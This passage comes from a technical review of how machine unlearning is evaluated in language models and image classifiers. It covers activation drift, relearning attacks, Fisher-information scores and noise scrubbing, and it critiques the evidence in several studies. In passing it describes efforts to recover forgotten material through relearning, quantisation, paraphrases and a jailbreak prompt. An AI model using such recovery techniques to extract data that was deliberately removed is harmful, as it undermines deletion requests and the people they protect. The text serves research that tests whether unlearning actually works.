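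### Four regimes of forgetting

The most extensive use of these scores is in "Unlearning Isn't Deletion", which Xu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their main experiments used two language models. Yi-6B had to forget abstracts of scientific papers and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B had to forget mathematics problems. They compared six methods:

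- gradient ascent alone
- gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set
- gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set
- NPO alone
- NPO with the same penalty
- random labelling

Single unlearning applies one removal request to the model, while continual unlearning applies up to 100 in a row, each to the model produced by the previous one. After a single request, Xu and colleagues tried relearning on the whole forget set. After a series, they also tried relearning on text from the retain set and on unrelated text.

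They sort the outcomes by whether performance on the retain set collapses along with performance on the forget set, and by whether relearning restores performance on the forget set.

| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set collapses too | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| Retain set largely unaffected | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |

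The last of these, lasting and targeted forgetting, is the aim of unlearning. The categories have no numerical thresholds, so some classifications are debatable. For example, Xu and colleagues class NPO after six requests at a high learning rate as reversible, but relearning did not restore forget accuracy, which was 78.9% originally, 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning.

Single unlearning requests caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's forget accuracy from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. Relearning restored forget accuracy to about 77% in models treated with random labelling or with gradient ascent plus the output penalty. PCA similarity and CKA with the original model stayed close to 1 in every layer, and the activations shifted only slightly.

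The results of continual unlearning depended heavily on the learning rate. At low rates, CKA recovered after relearning. At the highest rate, gradient ascent reduced it to almost zero in most layers, and relearning did not restore it. Training on the retain set or penalising output changes reduced the damage but did not prevent it. NPO preserved much more of the original structure, and random labelling caused moderate changes that were partly reversible. When forgetting was catastrophic, activations for the retain set and for unrelated text drifted in much the same way as those for the forget set.

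### Does drift predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues argue that the mean PCA distance indicates before relearning whether a model will recover. Their main evidence comes from Yi-6B after 100 requests by gradient ascent:

| Learning rate | State | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Distance, forget set | Distance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 | 6.9 |
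| | Relearned | 80.8% | 65.2% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| | Relearned | 80.0% | 65.0% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Unlearned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133.2 | 121.5 |
| | Relearned | 2.1% | 1.8% | 104.6 | 95.3 |

Here the distance adds information to the behavioural metrics. At both of the higher learning rates, the unlearned model had collapsed, scoring between 19% and 20% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option quiz on which guessing would give 20%. After relearning, the model with the smaller distance scored 70.2%, while the model with the larger distance still scored 19.7%. The difference in distance was also larger than the variation between runs. Over four random seeds, the 95% interval for the distance was 1.7 to 21.4 at the middle learning rate and 60 to 206 at the highest.

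But the model with the large distance is the ruined one from the membership-inference experiment, and its activations had drifted almost as far on the retain set as on the forget set. Its failure to recover shows that a short round of fine-tuning could not repair a broken language model, not that particular data had been erased. The learning rate also distinguishes the two outcomes in this comparison as well as the distance does, although an outside auditor might not know the learning rate.

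Better evidence for the claim comes from four other methods that left the model more usable. At the highest learning rate, the greater a method's distance, the less it recovered. UnDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, had a distance of 24.7 and recovered to 61.3%. AltPO, a relative of NPO that also rewards alternative answers, had a distance of 31.8 and recovered to 52.4%. The figures were 40.3 and 45.5% for RMU, and 45.7 and 41.2% for PDU, which treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with explicit constraints. Relearning also restored most of their retain accuracy.

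The relationship breaks down when one compares different models and methods:

| Model and method | Distance before relearning | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, higher rate | 33.9 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 40.4 | 48.4% | 77.0% |
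| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 49.5 | 30.1% | 45.2% |

One model showed no recovery at a distance of 34, while another recovered almost fully at a distance of 40. Differences in activation scale between the models could explain this, but not the first two rows, which come from the same model. In those rows, NPO moved the activations half as far as gradient ascent, yet the model recovered much less after NPO.

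Recovery also depends on the relearning data. Xu and colleagues took one unlearned Yi-6B model, with a forget accuracy of 0.0% and a distance of 31.7, and relearned it on different kinds and amounts of text. The amounts are relative to the size of the forget set:

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
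| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The same model's forgetting can look completely reversible or completely irreversible, depending on the row and column of the table. Xu and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten material without further training, using 4-bit quantisation, paraphrased inputs, a jailbreak prompt and five worked examples from the forget set, but forget accuracy never rose above 0.03%. They acknowledge that drift predicts recovery only when the source and amount of relearning data are fixed.

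The unrelated text contained nothing from the forget set, so the recovery suggests that much of what the model needed was still in its weights. But without a retrained model, one can't tell how much of the 65.7% reflects information about the forget set and how much reflects a general ability to predict text, which the model had also lost.

The same problem affects the one case that Xu and colleagues call seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic. They combined gradient ascent and training on the retain set with WAGLE, which restricts updates to the most influential weights. After 50 requests, Yi-6B's forget accuracy was 37.8% and its retain accuracy 55.9%. The distance was 11.8 on the forget set and 6.3 on the retain set, so the drift was more targeted than before. Relearning raised forget accuracy only to 46.9%.

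That distance is almost the same as the 11.5 measured in the first experiment, where the model recovered fully. But the first experiment used the forget set for relearning, while this one used half as much text, taken from the retain set. In the table above, even 60% of the usual amount of retain-set text brought a fully reversible model back only to 45.2%. A second WAGLE experiment used the full amount of unrelated text, and forget accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.5%. This is better evidence of lasting change, because the same amount of unrelated text had restored most of the accuracy of the model treated with gradient ascent. However, Xu and colleagues do not report relearning the WAGLE models on the forget set, which would have been the hardest test.

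They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a link between drift and recovery. They write the unlearned weights of layer i as Wᵢ + Eᵢ and expand the change in the network's output into terms that contain one Eᵢ, two, and so on. If the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the first kind of term dominates. Large changes spread over many layers interact, and Xu and colleagues expect these interactions to make the damage permanent. If E′ is the resulting change in a layer's activations, the PCA shift is at most of order ‖E′‖, and PCA similarity falls by at most the order of

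‖E′‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances along the first two components.

These results show that a small change in the activations produces a small drift, so a large shift requires a large change. PCA similarity, however, can fall sharply without a large change, because the main direction rotates easily when λ₁ and λ₂ are close. Diagnosing an unlearned model requires using the drift to infer what the network has lost, and nothing in the theory supports that inference.

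### Fast suppression and slow drift

Drift can continue long after a network's behaviour has changed. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the network had learned. Each rule expands one symbol into two, further rules expand each of those into two more, and so on. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, or synonyms. Luo and colleagues trained transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the rules, in one case half of them.

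The networks soon stopped generating the deleted expansions. Luo and colleagues measured how much the activations changed when an allowed expansion in the input was replaced with a deleted synonym. For a long time the activations hardly differed, so the networks still represented the two as equivalent. The networks could also still use deleted expansions earlier in a sequence to predict what came next. The activations for the two synonyms separated only after orders of magnitude more training, and these predictions became worse at about the same time.

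Suppression took a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and losing the representations took a time proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Steps of size η in a consistent direction cover a distance d in about d/η steps. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so the typical distance after t steps is η√t, and covering d takes about d²/η² steps. In support of this account, pulling the weights towards their values before fine-tuning delayed or prevented the loss of the representations.

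If the same rule held for gradient ascent, which Luo and colleagues did not test, a sixfold increase in learning rate would make suppression happen 6 times sooner and the loss of representations 36 times sooner. This might partly explain why Xu and colleagues found lasting drift mainly at their highest rate. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation between suppression and loss in a transformer that they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one, so it isn't confined to artificial grammars. Low drift soon after fine-tuning is what we would expect from suppression.

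Some of the drift that unlearning causes may have nothing to do with forgetting. Chen and colleagues took models that had already reached a target level of forgetting and trained them to behave more like the original on other text, while trying to preserve the forgetting. Internal displacement generally fell, and forgetting scores hardly changed. They call the part that can be reversed in this way "recoverable drift". In their own unlearning method, the rule is that each targeted answer must stay below a fixed level of support. The support for answer a to question q is

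S = (1/|a|) · [log p(a|q) − log p(a|q̄)],

averaged over several wordings, where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer and q̄ is a similar question without the targeted fact. Unlearning has to lower S by at least log 2, which means that the question's effect on the probability of each token has to halve.

This is good evidence that drift and forgetting scores don't always change together. It doesn't show that the repaired models had lost the information, since all the forgetting scores are behavioural. Chen and colleagues also measured the displacement on text unrelated to the forgotten facts, and only in directions that matter for such text. A reduction there means less damage, but it gives no information about the forget set.

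### Large and small directions

PCA similarity and the mean PCA distance use only the first one or two principal components. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a reason to think that these are the wrong ones for finding lasting change. They used Llama-3.1-8B, with questions about cyberattacks from the WMDP benchmark as the forget set, and computed the principal components of the original model's activations in every layer. For each component v, they then recorded how far unlearning moved the activations along it and how much of that movement relearning reversed:

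recovery ratio = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, v⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − hₒ, v⟩,

where hₒ, hᵤ and hᵣ are the original, unlearned and relearned activations. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along v, and relearning moves it back to 9.2, the ratio is 0.9.

The first few components accounted for most of the variance, and gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along them. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but it reversed much less of the movement along minor components, which have little variance. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, RMU and other objectives, with forget sets of different sizes, and when they trained only a small set of added weights.

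Two theorems explain this under simplifying assumptions. If σ² is the variance along a component, the average squared movement caused by unlearning is proportional to σ², apart from a small noise term. After T steps of relearning, the recovery ratio is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

with c a positive constant. Suppose that relearning has reversed 99% of the movement along a major component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives only 4.5%. The proof replaces the network with a linear approximation around its original weights and assumes that a change made for one text carries over equally to all others. It also assumes that the relearning data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues say that the linear approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

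Activations that move mainly along the major components can still lose information stored in the minor ones. If the squared movement along each component is proportional to its variance, every component moves by about the same amount relative to its own spread. A small movement along a minor component could therefore destroy a fact stored there, as with the birthplace in the four-question example.

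To test whether the difference matters in practice, Xiao and colleagues designed a method that removes the major components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor ones. They retrained the unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. Because the tested facts were not in the relearning data, this is a better test of residual information than relearning and testing on the same examples.

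The original model's accuracy was 57.6%, and guessing would give 25%. The starting point was a strong existing combination of methods, which pushes the activations away from their old values and filters common directions out of the weight updates. In runs matched for forget accuracy, relearning raised this combination's accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9%, but only from 23.9% to 32.6% when the major components were removed from the loss. Another comparison showed that the choice of directions matters. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with the top 32 directions removed, 36.9% with 32 from further down the list removed, and 37.6% with 32 random ones removed.

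The effect is smaller in other settings. Adding the method to plain RMU lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Xiao and colleagues also added a rival technique, which searches for weights whose loss is insensitive to small changes, to the same strong combination. On the cyberattack questions, it did better than the new method, with accuracy reaching only 28.5% after relearning. Their explanation of why the new method works may be right, but avoiding the major components is evidently not the only way to make unlearning last.

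Relearning can therefore easily undo much of the movement that the mean PCA distance measures. If an unlearning method made lasting changes only to minor components, the distance would stay small, and the forgetting would look reversible by Xu and colleagues' reasoning. A more informative score would report the movement along many components separately, each relative to its own variance. It would still show only where the activations had changed, so finding out whether a particular fact had survived would take a further test.

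### Drift after the best linear correction

Part of any drift is harmless because a later layer, or a newly trained classifier, could correct for it. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, remove that part before measuring the rest. Let hₜ(x) be a layer's activations for input x just after the network learned task t, and hₜ₊ₙ(x) the activations after n more tasks. Their "representation discrepancy" is

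D = min over T of max over x of ‖hₜ(x) − T hₜ₊ₙ(x)‖,

where T is any linear map and x ranges over the training inputs of task t. In words, they choose the linear correction that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones, and report the largest remaining error.

If D is small, a linear classifier C that worked on the old activations has a counterpart, CT, that works on the new ones, because C T hₜ₊ₙ(x) is close to C hₜ(x). But D can also be large when such a counterpart exists, because of one unusual input or the loss of a feature that the task never needed. In the four-question example, D is 1 when the birthplace is gone and 0 for both changes that keep it readable, so D is correct in all three cases. However, 1 is only a tenth of the length of the activations, and a change that small could easily be mistaken for noise in a real network.

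Kim, Kim and Sohn prove an upper bound on D:

D ≤ μcR · (ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1).

Here R is the length of the layer's largest activation on task t, and μ and c are constants that describe how much the layers shrink their inputs. The ratio ω is the largest uncorrected drift in the layer below divided by the length of that layer's largest activation. As ω grows, the fraction rises from 0 to about 1.21 and then settles at 1. Kim, Kim and Sohn call these the forgetting and saturation phases. They also derive a limit on how fast saturation can occur, which is higher for layers nearer the output and lower for wider networks.

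The theory rests on three assumptions:

- For each layer, some linear map turns the later weights into the earlier ones. This always holds if the later weight matrix is square and invertible, and Kim, Kim and Sohn found it to be nearly true in several trained networks.
- The uncorrected drift grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. Earlier work had proved that it grows no faster than that, but not that it grows as fast.
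- Each new task changes the weights by a limited amount relative to their size, and by less in wider networks.

The bound is of little use for describing the saturation phase. The map T = 0 turns every activation into zero and leaves an error of at most R, so D can never exceed R. Because μ and c are both at least 1 by definition, the bound settles no lower than R. An upper bound also can't prove that deeper layers forget more, only that they could.

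The experiments are more convincing. Kim, Kim and Sohn trained a nine-block image network on 50 successive tasks made from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classes, and used linear probes to measure how much each layer had forgotten about the first task. Forgetting increased over roughly the first ten later tasks and then levelled off. Forgetting was greater and levelled off sooner in deeper layers, and it was slower in wider networks. The result for depth agrees with what Ramasesh and colleagues found with CKA and by resetting layers. The discrepancy followed the probe results fairly closely, with a linear fit explaining 88% of the variation on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet.

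The discrepancy levelled off while the network still retained, by this measure, a good deal of its first task. In every layer, the discrepancy between the network after its first task and after its last, 49 tasks later, was far smaller than that between the network after its first task and an untrained network.

The discrepancy would be harder to use on a language model with a small forget set. With 4,096 features and only 100 questions, some linear map will usually match the two sets of activations perfectly, which is the objection Kornblith and colleagues raised against CCA-type scores. A fair test would have to fit the map on one set of questions and measure the error on others, and it would need many more questions than most forget sets contain.

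## Fisher information and curvature

Fisher information is computed from gradients, which show how a network's outputs would change if its weights did, whereas activations show what the network computes for an input. Researchers use it in continual learning to protect old skills, and in unlearning both to remove information and to judge how much is left. It is hardest to justify as a test of forgetting, partly because researchers use the name for quantities that measure different things.

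### Sensitivity, stored information and leakage

Usually, Fisher information means the sensitivity of a network's outputs to its weights. Let p(y|x; θ) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives answer y to input x. Over inputs x₁ to xₙ, the Fisher information matrix is

F(θ) = Σᵢ E_{y∼p(y|xᵢ; θ)}[∇log p(y|xᵢ; θ) ∇log p(y|xᵢ; θ)ᵀ].

The expectation in the Fisher information matrix F is over the network's own predictions, so it doesn't depend on the correct answers. Each diagonal entry is the expected squared gradient for one weight. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ. The matrix also approximates the curvature of the loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural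 Gradient Descent* (2019) that this approximation is exact if the network fits its data perfectly and can get worse as the network's errors grow.

This formula has no term for training. One could compute F for photographs the network has never seen, and the values could be as large as for its training data.

The information that the weights hold about a dataset is a different quantity. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) calls it I(w; D), which stands for

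I(w; D) = E_D[KL(p(w|D) ‖ p(w))].

Here p(w|D) is the distribution of weights that training on dataset D produces, and p(w) is its average over possible datasets. The value is zero if the weights are constant or pure noise, and large if they memorise the data.

Shannon's mutual information is different from Fisher information, but the two are related through the precision that the weights need. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) describes the information in the weights as a trade-off between the noise added to them and the resulting loss in performance. If a weight between −1 and 1 has to be right to within 0.01, it has about 100 distinguishable values and can hold up to 6.6 bits. If an error of 0.5 does no harm, two values are enough, and the weight holds at most one bit. A sensitive weight can therefore hold more information, but that information need not be about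 the forget set, because a model retrained without that set also needs precise weights.

Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, measure how much a released model gives away about particular training records. They treat the released model h as the random result of training on D, and define

I_h(D) = −E_h[∇²_D log p(h|D)].

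These derivatives are with respect to the values in the data, not the weights. If the largest singular value of this matrix is at most η², the model has a "Fisher information loss" of η. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, then says that

Var(ẑ) ≥ 1/η²

for any unbiased estimate ẑ of a value z in the training data, meaning an estimate that is right on average.

The simplest case is a model consisting of one number, the average of 100 people's values, released with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01. Changing one person's value by 1 moves the average by 0.01. In general, η is the size of this effect divided by σ, so here η = 1, and no unbiased estimate of that person's value can have a standard deviation below 1. An attacker who knows the other 99 values can estimate the missing one by multiplying the released average by 100 and subtracting the rest. This also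 multiplies the noise by 100, so the estimate's error has a standard deviation of exactly 1.

This quantity comes closest to what a deletion request is about. If someone retrains a model without a record, changing that record has no effect on the weights, so η for the record is zero. The guarantee requires random noise in training, because otherwise p(h|D) has no usable derivatives. Hannun and colleagues give efficient formulas only for models such as linear and logistic regression, not for deep networks. The simple form of the bound also ignores biased guesses, which can be more accurate. For example, if all the values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who always guesses 0.5 without looking at the model is never wrong by more than 0.5.

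### Elastic weight consolidation

A network with P weights has a Fisher matrix with P² entries. For a model with six billion weights, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁹ numbers, far too many to store. Most researchers therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight, and use that number as a measure of the weight's importance.

The best-known use of these numbers is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After the network has learned task A, they compute the diagonal entries Fᵢ on that task. While it learns task B, they minimise

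L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ_{A,i})²,

where L_B is the loss on task B, θ_{A,i} is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.05 if its Fisher value is 10, and only 0.0005 if its Fisher value is 0.1.

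The penalty has a Bayesian justification. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the posterior distribution of the weights after task A by a Gaussian centred on the learned weights, in which the weights are uncorrelated and weight i has variance 1/Fᵢ. Learning task B then means finding weights that fit the new data and are still probable given the data from task A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Plain training made the network forget the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in a row, and its error rates grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic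 forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison with shuffled and rotated digits. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well.

In a harder test, networks learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times. Each game played at human level or better earned one point, for a maximum total of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1. EWC let the networks play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks.

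Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used the Fisher values to see whether two tasks relied on the same weights. When the tasks differed only in a small square of shuffled pixels, the important weights overlapped throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the overlap shrank in the early layers but stayed high near the output, where both tasks used the same ten digit labels.

These results show that Fisher values contain useful information about importance, but a low value is poor evidence that a weight is unimportant. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game and added noise to its weights to test this. Noise that was larger for weights with low Fisher values did less harm than equal noise on all weights. They then added noise only in directions that, according to the Fisher estimate, had no effect on the output. This hurt the score as much as the noise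 scaled by the Fisher values had. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights did not matter. For the same reason, an unlearned model's weights could have Fisher values near zero on the forget set and still affect the model's responses.

### Recall, guessing and suppression with one weight

A model with a single weight w shows why Fisher values are hard to interpret as a measure of forgetting. The model answers a yes-or-no question. Its input is always 1, the correct answer is yes, and it gives yes a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − p if the answer is yes, and −p if it is no. Averaging the squares over the model's own predictions gives the true Fisher information:

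F = p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p).

Many researchers instead compute the "empirical Fisher", which uses the correct answer in place of the model's predictions. For n inputs with correct answers yᵢ, it is

F̃(θ) = Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ; θ) ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ; θ)ᵀ.

In the one-weight model, this is (1 − p)².

| State of the model | w | p | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident recall | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
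| Guessing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Confident suppression | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The true Fisher is the same for confident recall and confident suppression. It is highest when the model is guessing, as a retrained model with no relevant information would. The empirical Fisher differs between recall, guessing and suppression, but it keeps rising as the model suppresses the answer, well past its value for guessing. A model that is confidently wrong about a yes-or-no question still contains the answer, because anyone can recover it by reversing the model's output.

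In this small model, the empirical Fisher also adds no information to the behavioural metrics. If L = −log p is the loss on the correct answer, then F̃ = (1 − e^(−L))², so the loss determines it. In a larger network, the gradient also depends on the features and the other weights, but the output error still affects it strongly.

Kunstner and colleagues warn that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher, because it uses labels from the data instead of labels drawn at random from the model's predictions. The two agree only if the model's predictions match the way the labels really vary, and Kunstner and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. They also show that using the empirical Fisher to guide training can make the steps worse than those of ordinary gradient descent, even when fitting a straight line.

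They were mainly concerned with training, but unlearning makes the problem worse. Gradient ascent, for example, deliberately moves the model's predictions on the forget set away from the correct labels, so the empirical and true Fisher differ most on the data that matters. Large errors also weaken the link between the true Fisher and the curvature of the loss.

It is often unclear which version a study has used. Statisticians also use "empirical" for the formula with the model's own predictions, because it uses a sample of inputs. Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have re-implemented EWC with the empirical version. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) reports that the most common way of computing Fisher information in continual learning is an even cruder approximation.

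### Scrubbing weights with noise

Fisher information can also guide the removal of data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, set out to defend against an attacker who can inspect the weights. They measure the remaining information by

KL(P(S(w)|D) ‖ P(S₀(w)|D_r)),

where D is all the training data, D_r is the retain set, S is the unlearning procedure, and S₀ is some procedure that doesn't use the forget set. If the divergence is zero, the unlearned weights have the same distribution as weights that never depended on the forget set. Processing the weights cannot increase it, so it limits what any probe or membership attack could extract from them. It is therefore about the data in a way that the sensitivity of the outputs is not.

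If the loss were exactly quadratic and training had converged, one step would turn the original weights w into the retrained ones: w − B⁻¹∇L_r(w), where L_r is the loss on the retain set and B its curvature. The loss of a real network isn't quadratic, so Golatkar and colleagues add noise to hide the remaining difference. They approximate B by the diagonal Fisher. This turned out to be too crude for the step itself but good enough for choosing the noise, so they left out the step:

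S(w) = w + (λσ²)^(1/4) · F^(−1/4) · n.

Here F is the diagonal Fisher on the retain set, n is standard Gaussian noise, σ² describes how far the original weights are likely to be from the retrained ones, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and accuracy. A weight with a Fisher value of 16 gets half as much noise as a weight with a value of 1, while a weight with a value of 0.0001 gets ten times as much. Most of the noise therefore falls on weights that have little effect on the model's predictions for the retain set, in the hope that any information they store is about the forget set.

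The noise also makes it possible to bound the remaining information:

KL ≤ ½ · E[(w − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w′)],

where w′ are the weights retrained from the same random seed and Σ is the covariance of the noise. If a single weight differs by 0.1 between the two models and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.5 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Ten times as much noise lowers it to 0.005 nats.

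Golatkar and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a collection of photographs of ten celebrities. They removed either 100 images from one class or the whole class.

| Forget set | Test error, retrained | Test error, scrubbed | Forget error, retrained | Forget error, scrubbed | Bound, thousands of nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 10.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 8.0% | 3.3 |
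| Lacuna-10, one class | 18.4% | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 14.6% | 19.8% | 19.3% | 23.3% | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 21.1% | 23.7% | 100% | 100% | 458.1 |

For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bound is 334 nats per image, or about 480 bits. A single bit is enough to say whether an image was in the training set, so the bound rules out very little. The true amount may be far smaller, because the bound is only an upper limit and assumes an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and can use any method to read the weights. In a toy logistic regression problem, where Golatkar and colleagues could train the model 100 times and compare the distributions of weights directly, less than one nat remained.

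Mercuri and colleagues describe a stricter guarantee, ε-certified removal, in which the probability of any set of outputs stays within a factor of e^ε of its value under retraining. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities differ by at most about 11%. A divergence of thousands of nats is much too large to imply a comparable guarantee.

The bound also depends on stable training, meaning that removing a few examples must barely change the final weights. To improve stability, Golatkar and colleagues first trained their networks on related images and then fine-tuned them at a low learning rate. The forget set should also be small, because with λ fixed, the bound rose as they removed more images.

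Relearning gave better evidence that the method had removed something. Networks treated with gradient ascent or random labelling relearned the forget set quickly, while scrubbed networks took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed. Random labelling also caused a "Streisand effect", where the attempt to hide the images made them more noticeable, because the networks' confidence on them dropped almost exactly to chance level and a retrained model's did not.

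*Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) later found that Fisher scrubbing had to increase error considerably on the retain and test sets to match a newer method's level of forgetting, and that it could itself cause a Streisand effect.

### The efficacy score

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, turned the empirical Fisher into a test of unlearning that needs no retrained model. They add up its diagonal and average over the forget set D_f:

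i(θ) = (1/|D_f|) · Σ ‖∇log p(y|x; θ)‖², and efficacy = 1/i(θ).

Despite its name, a lower efficacy is supposed to mean better forgetting. Becker and Liebig describe i(θ) both as the amount of information the weights carry about the data and as the uncertainty of the weights. But they expect forgetting to reduce the information and increase the uncertainty, so i(θ) cannot measure both. The score is consistent with i(θ) as uncertainty, since efficacy falls when i(θ) rises.

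In the one-weight model, the efficacy is 10,000 for confident recall, 4 for guessing and 1.02 for confident suppression. By this score, suppression is the best of the three results, better than guessing, where the model has no information.

Becker and Liebig warn that accuracy and membership attacks can be misleading when only a network's classifier has changed, but the efficacy score has the same weakness. A network with a new random classifier makes large errors on the forget set, which tend to produce large gradients and therefore a low efficacy score.

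Becker and Liebig tested the hypotheses that forgetting always lowers the efficacy and that a lower efficacy always means a less successful membership attack. They used small image classifiers trained on 100 images per class from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. They removed between 1% and 100% of one class by retraining, by Fisher scrubbing, or by amnesiac unlearning, which records the weight changes from each batch during training and then subtracts the changes caused by batches that contained a forgotten image.

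Becker and Liebig had to reject both hypotheses. After retraining, efficacy fell further as the forget set grew, as they had predicted. After amnesiac unlearning, efficacy was lower than in the original model but rose as the forget set grew. For this method, lower efficacy also went with more successful membership attacks, the opposite of the pattern for the other two methods. Becker and Liebig explain that amnesiac unlearning moves the network back towards its untrained state, while the other methods aim for something close to a retrained model. On MNIST, removing a whole class with amnesiac unlearning reduced accuracy on the retained images from 100% to 13%. Efficacy therefore depends on the kind of change an unlearning method makes, as well as on how much the network forgets.

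The results for Fisher scrubbing are another reason for caution. Scrubbing lowered the efficacy score slightly, but the networks still classified every forgotten MNIST image correctly. Becker and Liebig attribute the small effect to limits on the Fisher values in the implementation they copied. For a single image, the case most like an ordinary deletion request, the score ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³ across the original models, and forgetting the image hardly changed it.

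Computing the efficacy requires a separate gradient for each example. Becker and Liebig propose an upper bound that takes less computation because it averages the gradients before squaring. In their experiments, the bound ranked the outcomes in the same order as the efficacy. But gradients can cancel out when averaged. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the efficacy is 1 and the upper bound is infinite.

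### Fisher spectra after unlearning

Xu and colleagues computed the diagonal of the empirical Fisher in their experiments on reversible forgetting, for each layer of the original, unlearned and relearned models. They plotted the values as histograms, which they call spectra. A shift to the left means that more weights have low Fisher values. They interpret this as a sign that the loss is flatter and that the weights influence the model's predictions less.

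After a single unlearning request, the spectra moved only slightly, and relearning restored them. After many requests, gradient ascent and its variants shifted them further to the left as the learning rate or the number of requests increased. In the middle and deep layers, the peaks moved by several orders of magnitude. Relearning restored the spectra at moderate settings but not at the most aggressive ones. NPO and random labelling caused smaller shifts, which mostly disappeared after relearning, though some layers stayed displaced at extreme settings.

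Suppression raises the empirical Fisher in the one-weight example but can lower it in a deep network, where a weight's gradient depends on both the error at the output and how strongly the weight influences that output. Suppression increases the error, so a fall in the Fisher values must come from weaker influence. If a weight's influence drops by a factor of 1,000, its Fisher value drops by a factor of a million. One possible cause is that the activations grow. Language models rescale their activations between layers, so when these become very large, a given change to a weight affects the output less. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

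A weight can also lose its influence because a later layer does not use what it computes. Suppose the weight on the Valparaíso feature in a language model's head falls to zero. If the encoder weights that compute the feature serve no other purpose, they no longer affect the output, and their Fisher values fall to zero. But the encoder still computes the feature, and a probe could read it. The head's weight on the feature could still have a large Fisher value, so someone who looked only at Fisher values in the middle layers would mistake suppression for erasure.

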